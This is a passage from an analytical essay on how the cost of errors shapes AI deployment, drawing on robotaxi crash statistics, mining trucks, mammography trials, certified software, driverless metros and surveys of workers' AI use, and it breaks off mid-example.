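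Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence, based on who has to pay rather than on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims 92% lower. Against drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains very little of the advantage. But Waymo helped with this study as well, and Quartz notes that critics want more evaluations without the company's involvement.

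Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, which lowers its injury rate because there is no one inside to hurt. In Jang's data, about 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes overall, but in 44% of those with a rider. If we raise Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, as though every car had carried a passenger, it is about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. Airbag deployments provide another check because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat. The reduction in deployments is also 82%.

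No adjustment can make up for two gaps in the data. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles, as RAND's testing estimate would suggest. Instead it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo's simulation of past crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that its cars might cause. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo has driven few miles.

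Some critics accept all these numbers but reject human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than human drivers "better than nothing" but still unacceptable. Crash data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much error to tolerate. If a society decides that robotaxis should kill a hundredth as many people as human drivers do, driving becomes a harder task for AI even if the roads and the software stay the same.

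### The sceptics' case, checked against 2026

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done". By "done" he meant that people would no longer need a driving licence. He said that there were very few cars, that they did not make money, and that people in remote centres were more involved than passengers might think. Other sceptics add that Waymo's cars stay inside carefully mapped areas, and that the company arranged in 2018 to buy up to 82,000 vehicles but had only about 2,000 in service by August 2025.

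The fleet has grown by about 80% since then, if Bloomberg's estimates are right. It is still tiny, but a shortage of cars doesn't seem to have limited the service in California in mid-2026. Hubbard reports that between the second and third quarters, miles driven there rose 18% while rides fell 3%, and the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Waymo may have had more cars than customers wanted, or may have been sending cars to prepare new areas. It was also returning to freeways after a pause of more than two months.

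Waymo would not tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often its cars use remote assistance, but the figure is now available in its filings with the California regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles and about four times per 100 rides.

The 70 or so agents on duty in February, when Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, had less than two minutes for each ride. Each ride involves about ten miles of driving, including empty miles, which would take a human driver half an hour at an average of 20 miles per hour. The agents therefore work only about 6% of the hours that drivers would. Reuters reported that Waymo told Markey its agents respond within seconds, on average, and that the car usually resolves the problem itself before they answer. Karpathy was right that people are still involved, but Waymo has eliminated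 most of the driver's work.

By the same figures, the cars drive 99.5% of miles without stopping for help, which is two nines, and reach six nines per mile for avoiding injury crashes. They need help about 7,000 times as often as they are in a crash that injures someone. Much of the reliability comes from noticing trouble early and stopping, which turns a possible collision into a short delay, as Vendrov's point about digit-readers would suggest. So when a task has very little tolerance for crashes but a lot for hesitation, a developer can reduce crashes by letting the system hesitate. This has limits, because a car that stops in the wrong place is a hazard, and the agent may give bad advice.

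The service's profitability is harder to judge from outside, but some illustrative arithmetic helps. In February each car gave about 19 rides a day. At that rate, every $100,000 spent on a car that lasts five years adds about $2.90 to the cost of a ride. Remote assistance at $30 an hour would add about 90 cents, perhaps less because half of the agents work overseas. Neither cost looks prohibitive for a taxi business. But these figures leave out cleaning, charging, repairs, depots and maps, and a company that drives almost half its miles empty has to recover those costs from the other half. It also has to earn back more than 15 years of research spending. Karpathy may well be right about the business as a whole even if each extra ride pays for itself.

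The sceptics' case is strongest on whether AI can drive everywhere. Bloomberg's estimates of the service areas in 12 of Waymo's cities add up to about 1,500 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. Waymo then announced nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The five areas in its crash comparison get almost no snow, and Waymo has not yet published a comparison for Denver, which gets plenty. So the record shows that AI can drive more safely than people in the places Waymo has chosen, but not whether it can do so on mountain roads in winter.

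### Why it took so long

A lack of basic skill can't explain the whole delay, since Karpathy had a flawless ride in about 2014, six years before the public could ride in Phoenix. But that skill is still not common. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, free software designed to drive without a human, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as people do. Autoware.Universe has far less money behind it than Waymo, so its results are not a fair measure of what AI can do, but they suggest that competent driving still takes a great deal of specialised work.

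Karpathy's account best fits the years between the good demonstration and the first public rides, when the cars could handle an ordinary trip but Waymo had to make failures rare enough to remove the driver. Only Waymo could say how much of that time went into improving the software and how much into convincing the company that it was good enough.

In 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a figure of 79% at 56.7 million miles, and at 271.3 million it is 82%. The mileage grew 38-fold while the safety advantage hardly changed. This comparison may hide improvements in the cars, because they were also moving into new districts and cities. But if they were already this much safer than people in 2023, the failure rate on city streets can't be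 the main reason so few Americans could hail one.

The need for proof may better explain part of that delay. By the zero-failure formula, it takes under a million miles without an injury crash to show that a car is no worse than Waymo's human benchmark for such crashes, and about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show the same for those. Waymo relied on its safety case to open in Phoenix long before it had driven either distance without a driver. Statistical evidence on serious crashes came only with the paper on 56.7 million miles, described in a quote on ScienceBlog as the first study of its kind to reach such conclusions. Because that evidence arrived during deployment, a careful company or regulator had reason to keep expansion slow until then.

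Permits mattered in some places. California's regulator approved service in San Diego in mid-August 2026 and Waymo opened there about two weeks later, so the permit was probably the last obstacle. The regulator approved Sacramento at the same time, but Waymo said it would roll out service gradually across the newly approved areas. Permits don't explain the order of the early launches well. San Francisco and Los Angeles both opened before Austin, even though Waymo needs the state's approval to expand in California.

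## Matched comparisons: the same task with and without room for error

Waymo's record can't show how much of the wait for robotaxis came from the danger of errors, because the company was improving its software, gathering proof and seeking permits at the same time. A cleaner test would compare how early and how widely AI took over roughly the same task in settings where a failure is more or less serious. If a low tolerance for error causes the delay, AI should take over the task years earlier where failures are less serious.

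Real matched cases always differ in more than their room for error. Taking the driver out of a car, for example, also changes who pays for a crash and which laws apply, so part of any gap between the two versions may have nothing to do with the stakes.

### Tesla with and without a driver

Tesla offers the closest match, because its taxis run a modified version of the software it sells to owners. A few owners could use that software on city streets from October 2020, and by late 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for it could use it, as long as they watched the road. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car to monitor safety. Tesla started removing these monitors on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post very critical of the company. The driverless version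 therefore came more than five years after the supervised one.

The two also differ greatly in scale. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) cites Tesla's quarterly report for a figure of 1.74 million active customers of the supervised software, which came with over 75% of the new cars delivered in North America. For driverless vehicles, Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports 1,507 Teslas on the Texas register in mid-November. About half are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla covered 558,000 miles in its best driverless week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring.

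| | Under a watching driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| First customers on city streets | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Scale in late 2026 | 1.74 million customers | 1,507 vehicles registered in Texas |
| Miles per week | About 200 million | 558,000 in the best week to mid-October |
| Where | Most North American roads, nine EU countries | Parts of six urban areas in Texas and Florida |

A watching driver makes a large difference to safety, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000 of them. Together they crash once per million miles, which is better than the average American driver. Without the driver, the same software crashes every 1,000 miles, so it would have to make dangerous mistakes 1,000 times less often to match the pair.

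The driver and software together may also improve more slowly than the software alone. A driver who hasn't had to intervene for months tends to stop paying attention. If the software makes a tenth as many mistakes but the driver now misses one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the car crashes as often as before.

Fatal crashes can still happen when a human driver supervises the software. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man, and that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more such deaths in federal filings. Tesla redacts its accounts of these crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the software made an error that the driver missed, or whether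 anyone could have avoided the collisions.

Tesla argues that supervised driving is much safer than manual driving, mainly by comparing its own cars with the software on and off. An advantage of this comparison is that the same sensors record both kinds of crash. However, owners decide when to switch the software on, and they may do so when the driving is easy. The comparison also measures the driver and the software together, so it provides very little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

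### What Tesla's driverless record shows

In October, Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service, covering 3.1 million miles. Tesla claims the cars had no injuries or airbag deployments, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026). If the cars had injury crashes at that human rate, the chance of having none over that distance would be about one in 9,000. Tesla's benchmark works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, below the 3.77 that Waymo uses, so it doesn't look inflated.

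The zero is open to dispute, though. In September a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal report lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Even if we count it, there is only about a one in 900 chance that cars with the human injury rate would have had so few injuries. So the evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is fairly good, provided that Tesla reports its crashes fully and its benchmark suits the streets where the cars drive.

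Tesla had no crashes with a serious injury in 3.1 million miles. By the human benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers would average fewer than one such crash over that distance, so an average person had about an even chance of matching Tesla's record.

A count of all crashes makes the cars look much worse but, as with Waymo, it exaggerates the danger. Motorhead finds 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports up to September, or about one every 80,000 miles. In February, when nearly all of the fleet's miles had been with monitors, Fortune (2026) put the fleet's crash rate at four to eight times the human rate. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mile per hour across all 43 of Tesla's robotaxi reports.

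Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself, and the software had recognized this before the employee took over and hit something. Motorhead found no such case among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another American robotaxi company. Remote driving lets Tesla run its cars with software that gets stuck more often, but the remote drivers can cause failures too.

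### What else changed when the driver left

Tesla's two products differ in more than their tolerance for error. Owners buy and insure their own cars, while Tesla pays for its taxis and is responsible for their crashes. The driverless service also avoids highways, and only 113,000 of its 3.1 million miles were in the rain. These restrictions are partly a response to the stakes, since a company with no driver to take over will naturally start with easier roads.

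Regulation also affects how quickly the software is deployed. Tesla's supervised software reached the Netherlands only in April 2026, when Tesla won approval there, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). That was more than three years after its general release in North America, although a human watches the road in both places. Adapting the software to European roads may have taken some of that time, but the need for prior approval surely accounts for much of it. Within the United States, Tesla's taxis run without drivers in Texas but not in California, where Tesla lacks the permits that Waymo has.

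Further rules apply to the Cybercab because it has no steering wheel. On the day it entered service, NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, opened an audit of how Tesla had decided that the car meets federal standards. Tesla may have treated some of those standards as inapplicable to the car. The regulator has not stopped the service during the audit, and did not stop it in October when it began to assess a petition alleging that the taxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, 2026).

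After Tesla removed the driver, the service grew very quickly. The Texas register listed 42 Tesla vehicles in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), so the registered fleet grew about 36-fold in under six months. Registration only permits a car to operate and doesn't mean it is carrying riders. Distance grew almost as fast, from 380,000 driverless miles in late July to 3.1 million in mid-October. In Tesla's case, the low tolerance for error mostly delayed the start, because a carmaker that is satisfied with its software can add cars as quickly as it can build them.

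### Trucks in mines and on highways

Mining companies used driverless trucks long before anyone ran them on public roads. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began commercial driverless haulage at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and Rio Tinto started using the same system in Western Australia later that year. The research firm GlobalData estimated that the world's mines had about 2,000 autonomous haul trucks by mid-2024.

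The American company Aurora (2026) says it began driverless freight runs on highways between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, 17 years after driverless trucks started work at the mine in Chile. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat again, though Aurora said this observer did not drive. Early in 2026 Aurora had a few dozen trucks, and it hoped to have over 200 running without drivers by the end of the year.

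A failure in a mine can still be lethal, since the largest haul trucks carry well over 300 tonnes. The mine reduces the danger by separating trucks from people. A central computer assigns each truck its route and gives it permission to use a stretch of road. Gates and training keep most people out of the area, and every other vehicle there broadcasts its position. If a truck loses contact or senses an obstacle, it stops, which usually just delays some ore. This separation lowers the average loss *L* in the formula for error tolerance, because most failures happen away from people.

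The separation isn't perfect. In 2014, an autonomous truck at an Australian mine turned across the path of a water truck driven by a person, and the two collided. The autonomous truck was following its assigned route, but the water truck's driver did not know that the route included a turn. This kind of failure comes from mixing people with machines, as happens everywhere on public roads.

Mines had other reasons to automate early. They pay high wages to get drivers to remote places, and their trucks repeat the same trips day and night. One company also owns the road and everything on it, so it doesn't have to persuade a legislature or other road users. These conditions would favour driverless trucks even if a crash hurt nobody.

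A comparison between trucks of the same generation suggests a much shorter delay. Kodiak, another American company, put driverless trucks on private oilfield roads in Texas around the end of 2024, only a few months before Aurora's first highway run. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) describes Kodiak's founder as now giving priority to highways. If modern software reached empty dirt roads and public highways within months of each other, then the smaller room for error on highways does not explain most of the 17-year delay. The most likely explanation is that the earlier trucks lacked skill. The trucks of 2008 followed satellite positions along mapped routes and used radar to avoid obstacles, and they could not have predicted that a car on a highway was about to cut in. However, Kodiak and Aurora use different software, so this comparison is only suggestive.

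Aurora also reduces risk by parking its trucks in bad weather. Weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, until a software release let the trucks drive in rain, fog and heavy wind. Freight can usually wait for a storm to pass. A human-driven truck loses less time to weather but has to stop when its driver reaches the legal limit on hours. Aurora says its trucks, which don't have that limit, can cut the time for the 1,000-mile trip between Fort Worth and Phoenix nearly in half. The saving *s* is therefore larger than a driver's wages, which gives the company a good reason to accept the cost of proving that its trucks are safe.

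### Scans with and without a radiologist

In the forgiving version of medical image reading, software gives a radiologist a second opinion or moves urgent scans to the top of the list. In the unforgiving version, the software issues the report and no doctor looks at the image. American regulators approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998. They first authorized software to make a diagnosis from a medical image without a doctor's interpretation about 20 years later, in 2018.

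The best evidence on assistance comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, an AI system scored each one for the risk of cancer on a scale from 1 to 10. A single radiologist then read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could also see the AI's score and the suspicious areas it had marked. These are the main results, which the researchers published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and *The Lancet* in 2026:

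| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same share of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The most important check is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, because readers missed some of them. The AI group had slightly fewer of these. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI group did worse by more than a set margin, and found that it did not.

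MASAI doesn't show that the AI could have worked alone, because at least one radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram. It does show that an AI reading mammograms has a much easier standard to meet than a self-driving car. Even with two radiologists reading every image, about a quarter of the cancers were found only after screening. Some of those had grown since the screening, but expert readers clearly miss cancers fairly often. Testing is also more practical, since a comparison of this quality took about 106,000 women and a few years rather than billions of miles of driving.

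Even so, regulators have approved very few systems to report alone, and those few are used where a mistake does limited harm. In 2018, American regulators authorized IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. In its trial of 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. When it finds damage, it refers the patient to an eye doctor. If it misses some, the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next yearly test to catch it, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. In Europe, a system called ChestLink has been approved since 2022 to report chest X-rays alone, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest.

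Error tolerance predicts this pattern, but permission hasn't led to wide use. A study of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 found only about 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics. Clinics have to buy a camera, change their routine and get an insurer to pay, none of which depends much on how dangerous an error is.

AI that reads scans has not reduced the demand for radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training them. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Mousa also noted that radiologists spend only a minority of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest on work such as talking to patients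 and other doctors, so an AI that read scans perfectly would still not do the whole job. Hospitals may also order more scans once each one takes less time to read.

The stakes therefore explain fairly well which images AI may read alone, but much less well why hospitals still employ so many radiologists.

### Code with tests and code with a certificate

Developers let AI write prototypes because they can throw a bad one away. In July 2026, AI agents also ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, although large programs that people already depend on seem less forgiving. The port took 11 days and came to 535,496 lines of code, and one engineer supervised it.

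That engineer can't have read it all carefully, so most of the checking must have been automatic. To finish in 11 days, a person working day and night would have to read over 2,000 lines an hour. Careful reviewers usually manage a few hundred, and at that rate the job would take most of a year.

A port is unusually easy to check because the old program already gives the right answer for any input, so developers can run both versions and compare the results. Bun's developers had also built up a large collection of tests over the years. If the new version misbehaves, users can reinstall the old one, which reverses most mistakes. Porting Bun was therefore a forgiving task, even though the program is big and complicated. With the same AI, porting a program that had no tests, or one whose faults could change a bank's records before anyone noticed, would be far riskier.

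The Space Shuttle's flight software was of a similar size and shows what that much code costs when failure is fatal. According to Charles Fishman's 1996 article in *Fast Company*, the program had about 420,000 lines, and each of the last three versions contained only one known error. About 260 people worked on it, with a budget of $35 million a year. The specification for one change affecting 6,366 lines ran to 2,500 pages.

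This was long before AI could write useful code, so it is evidence about the cost of checking rather than about AI's ability. But certified software still requires the same sort of work. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators apply to software in airliners, developers of the most critical code must trace every line to a written requirement and test the effect of every condition in every decision. People who did not write the code must do many of these checks. The standard allows automatically generated code, and developers don't have to certify the generator if they check its output as thoroughly as they would check a person's.

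So the rules let AI write such code but remove most of the benefit of writing it quickly. For example, the seL4 project produced a small operating system core with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Designing and writing about 8,700 lines of code took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. An AI that wrote the code instantly would have saved only 10% of the effort.

However, the same example suggests that AI may be well suited to some high-stakes work. Because a computer can check formal proofs, an AI could attempt the 20 person-years of proof as freely as a programming exercise. People would still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior, because the proof can't establish that. If AI becomes good at such proofs, some safety-critical software could become easier to automate than ordinary business software, where nobody has written down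 exactly what the program should do.

This pair differs in the effort needed for checking rather than in when AI was adopted, so it is weaker evidence about the speed of deployment than the other pairs. Certified projects also tend to use older tools and keep the same code for decades, and both would slow the adoption of AI regardless of the stakes.

### Trains without drivers

Automatic metros show that high stakes do not always prevent automation. A metro train carries hundreds of people, so a single failure could kill far more people than a robotaxi failure could. Yet driverless trains have carried the public in the French city of Lille since 1983, without using machine learning. By 2018 there were over 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro line in 42 cities, according to UITP, the international association of public transport operators.

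These trains need very little skill. The track steers them, and the signalling system detects where every train is and lets a train enter a section of track only when it is clear. If a train loses the signal, it brakes automatically. On many lines, glass doors along the platform keep people off the track. Engineers use the term *safe state* for the condition a system goes into when something goes wrong. For a metro train, this is standing still, because the signals hold back the train behind it.

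A system with a safe state, like Waymo's cars, can stop when it meets a situation it can't handle. Engineers can often make a train do this with simple equipment, such as a brake that needs power to stay off. But stopping works only if the system detects the fault. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the signal to change direction from reaching a driverless train's motors. The controls didn't detect the fault, and the train set off backwards into the buffers at the end of the line, injuring 14 people.

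If we arrange driverless transport by date, the order follows how easily a vehicle can stop and how well its operator can keep others away:

| Task | Driverless since | Can the operator keep others out? | What happens if the vehicle stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro trains | 1983 | Yes | Passengers wait |
| Mine trucks | 2008 | Mostly | Ore arrives late |
| City taxis | 2020 | No | A street may be blocked |
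| Highway freight | 2025 | No | Fast traffic may hit it unless it reaches the shoulder |
| Airliners | Not yet | Mostly | It can't stop in the air |

The order doesn't follow the number of people one failure could kill, since metros and airliners are at opposite ends of it. Machines have long had much of the skill needed to fly an airliner. A British airliner made the first automatic landing on a passenger flight in 1965, but more than 60 years later airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. The environment is also fairly closed, because air traffic control keeps other aircraft away. But an aircraft can't stop when something unexpected happens, so the pilots take the place of a safe state.

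Cost doesn't seem to explain this. Two pilots add little to the price of each ticket on a full plane, but a metro driver costs even less per passenger, and cities have automated metros anyway. The table shows that high stakes alone need not delay automation for long. It can't prove that a safe stop matters more than the stakes, because it covers only five tasks and the dates also depend on when the technology became available.

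Metros also show that a technology can spread slowly after the difficult problems are solved. In 2018, 35 years after Lille's opened, fully automated lines made up about 7% of the world's metro network. Converting an old line means installing platform doors and new signals while trains keep running, and cities usually wait until the old equipment wears out. Drivers' unions often object too. If a new AI product had spread as little, observers might think the task was still too hard for machines.

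In office work, the equivalent of a safe stop is to leave a task unfinished and ask a person. An AI agent that does this reliably can work on quite important documents. But the tests of agent reliability found that many agents are poor at judging when they are wrong. Like the train in Yokohama, an agent that enters a wrong figure with full confidence gives nobody a reason to stop it.

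## Usage data and surveys: whether the cost of error predicts adoption

Data on thousands of ordinary work tasks could provide a broader test than metros, mine trucks and mammograms. If the risk of serious mistakes slows AI adoption, then among tasks AI can do equally well, people should use it less for those where mistakes have worse consequences.

### Rating the cost of a mistake

The usual measure of how serious errors are in a job is the Consequence of Error rating in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in about 900 occupations and under what conditions. Workers rate from 1 to 5 how serious the result would usually be if they "made a mistake that was not easily correctable". The average across 894 occupations is 3.03, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that republishes the data.

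The question assumes that the mistake can't easily be corrected, so the answers don't show how often that is true. An accountant who can fix almost every wrong entry before anyone relies on it still has to rate the rare one that gets through. The rating is therefore closer to the loss *L* in the formula for error tolerance than to the tolerance itself. Each occupation also gets a single score, so a nurse's injections and paperwork count as equally risky.

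No published study seems to relate this rating to measured AI use while accounting for both AI's ability and physical work. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) comes closest. It used a language model to score O*NET's tasks on 35 traits, including the consequence of errors, and compared the scores with how often each task appeared in four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. People used Claude most for tasks that were more complex and required more creativity and thought. The complexity score averages five traits, including the consequence of errors, so the potential for serious consequences did not keep people from using AI for complex work. But the study compared each trait with usage separately, without controlling for anything else.

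A raw correlation of this kind can easily mislead. Suppose people use AI for half of all desk tasks and no manual ones, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. If three-quarters of high-stakes tasks are manual, but only a quarter of low-stakes tasks are, then people use AI for 12.5% of high-stakes tasks and 37.5% of low-stakes ones. This threefold gap could be mistaken for caution, but it comes entirely from the mix of manual and desk tasks. The bias can also run the other way, because many jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, such as computer security, consist of the screen work that language models do best.

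The data for a better test already exist. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) attaches O*NET's ratings for exactness and for responsibility for other people's safety to every task, though these too are averages for whole occupations. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each of the 18,796 O*NET tasks an AI agent could take over. The models also labelled whether each task needs a body, and whether law, a licence or liability requires a human to do it or sign it off. Among tasks that need no body and that agents can do equally well, a researcher could check whether people use AI less for those with such a requirement.

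By these ratings, 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks that agents could at least partly take over, but only 2.5% to tasks they could complete alone. For most of that 35.2%, a person would still have to do an essential step or check the result. Language models made these ratings, though a human who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers mostly agreed with them.

### What chat records can and can't show

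Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied a million conversations on Claude's website, along with the work that businesses send to Claude automatically from their own software. The tasks businesses sent most often tended to cost more to run than rarer ones. After the researchers allowed for other differences between tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use. At that rate, a task that costs ten times as much gets about half the use.

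"Cost" here means the price of running the model, not the harm a mistake could cause. The result suggests that businesses care more about what Claude can do and what the work is worth than about small differences in price. It doesn't show that they ignore the risk of errors. In 77% of this automated business use, businesses gave Claude a task to complete rather than having a person work through it with Claude, compared with about half of conversations on the website. However, the records end with Claude's answer, so they don't show whether employees checked the results.

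Microsoft's researchers tried to measure how useful AI is for each occupation. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, took two samples of about 100,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model sorted each conversation into O*NET's work activities, such as "analyze market or industry conditions". It did this once for what the user wanted and once for what the chatbot did, since someone who wants to fix a printer is getting a lesson in fixing printers. For each of the two, the occupation's score is

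score = sum over activities of *w* × *c* × *s*

Here *w* is the activity's weight in the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of the chatbot's use count as zero. The final score is the average of the two versions. Sales, computing and office support are among the highest-scoring groups. The scores match earlier predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73.

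The formula has no term for the cost of error. A language model judged whether the chatbot had completed each task, so an answer that the user accepted but later found to be wrong could count as a success.

Chat records also tend to leave out the information needed to judge the stakes. A request to shorten a page of text looks much the same whether the page is a lunch menu or the instructions for a drug. Copilot's records don't include the user's occupation, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues argue in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that classifiers without this information put too many chats into generic activities such as editing. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between the mix of tasks in Microsoft's data and the mix workers reported, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

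### Asking 14,000 workers

Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker named their occupation, saw its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, and selected the ones they did and the ones generative AI regularly helped them with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

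The researchers then compared actual use with a prediction from each task's "exposure", an earlier estimate of whether a language model and software built on it could at least halve the time the task takes. This is a rough way of allowing for ability. It removes much of the effect of physical work as well, because a chatbot doesn't halve the time it takes to lift a patient. These are some of the tasks for which the prediction was furthest off:

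| Task | Workers who use AI for it | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Evaluate the condition of patients or clients | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Check documents or materials for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Estimate the cost of projects | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Operate office equipment | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| Research laws and precedents | 50.1% | 27.8% |
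| Test sites or materials for environmental hazards | 37.9% | 8.9% |

Four of the ten tasks that fell furthest below prediction are medical, as we would expect if the cost of error held people back. In the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' summary, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the researchers write that privacy rules and the cost of errors "loom large" in such tasks, but they did not test either explanation. Medical tasks usually involve both confidential records and possible harm, so we can't tell from the survey which matters more.

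Other rows don't fit. Workers use AI far less than predicted for office equipment such as photocopiers, where a mistake hurts nobody, and far more than predicted for hazard testing, where missing an environmental hazard can poison people. Among occupations, the largest shortfall is for receptionists and information clerks, at 7.6% against a predicted 54%, although their mistakes rarely endanger anyone. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker computer skills, less reason to try new tools and less freedom over how they work. Information security analysts are near the top at 85.4%, although their mistakes can let attackers into a company's network.

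Whether workers use AI for a task depends more on the individual than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation, while the task and the individual together explain 44%. The usual cost of a mistake, like any other feature a task has for everyone who does it, can explain at most that 11%. It could still have a large effect on the share of workers who use AI for a task, because individual yes-or-no answers vary widely in any case. But two people doing the same job, with the same risks, often make different choices. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, so some of today's low figures may reflect a lack of practice.

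The survey also found no use of AI for driving trucks or assisting with medical procedures. This is almost no evidence of how far AI has spread in driving, because the survey defined generative AI as systems that create text, images, audio or video, which excludes driving software. Some of these tasks may also have had as few as 20 responses. If 20 workers all answer no, the true share of users could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as for a clean driving record.

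Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only whether people use AI for safety-critical tasks, not whether they let it work unsupervised. A doctor who asks a chatbot for ideas and then makes the decision herself counts as a user, just as a Tesla owner who watches the road uses driver assistance. The potential harm from an error might have little effect on whether people accept AI's help but a large effect on whether they let it work unsupervised.

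### Why near-perfect accuracy may not pay

An economic model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two could differ so much. It treats automation as a matter of degree. A firm can leave a task to people, let AI do part of it, or pay for an AI accurate enough to do it all.

In Li and colleagues' model, a task consists of many small classification decisions, such as whether a part on a production line has a crack. The AI must reach a required accuracy before it can replace people completely. Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises because data and computing have diminishing returns. Below the required accuracy, the AI still saves labour by narrowing down the options. If a worker has to choose among eight equally likely defects and the AI rules out six, the worker's uncertainty, measured in yes-or-no questions, drops from three to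 one. Li and colleagues assume that the time a person needs is related to this uncertainty, which mathematicians call entropy. The firm keeps buying accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Inspecting parts costs a firm $500,000 in wages over the life of an AI system. An AI that is right 90% of the time costs $10,000 to build and saves 90% of those wages. As in the earlier scaling formula with *a* = 0.5, each extra nine of accuracy (99%, then 99.9%) multiplies the building cost by 100.

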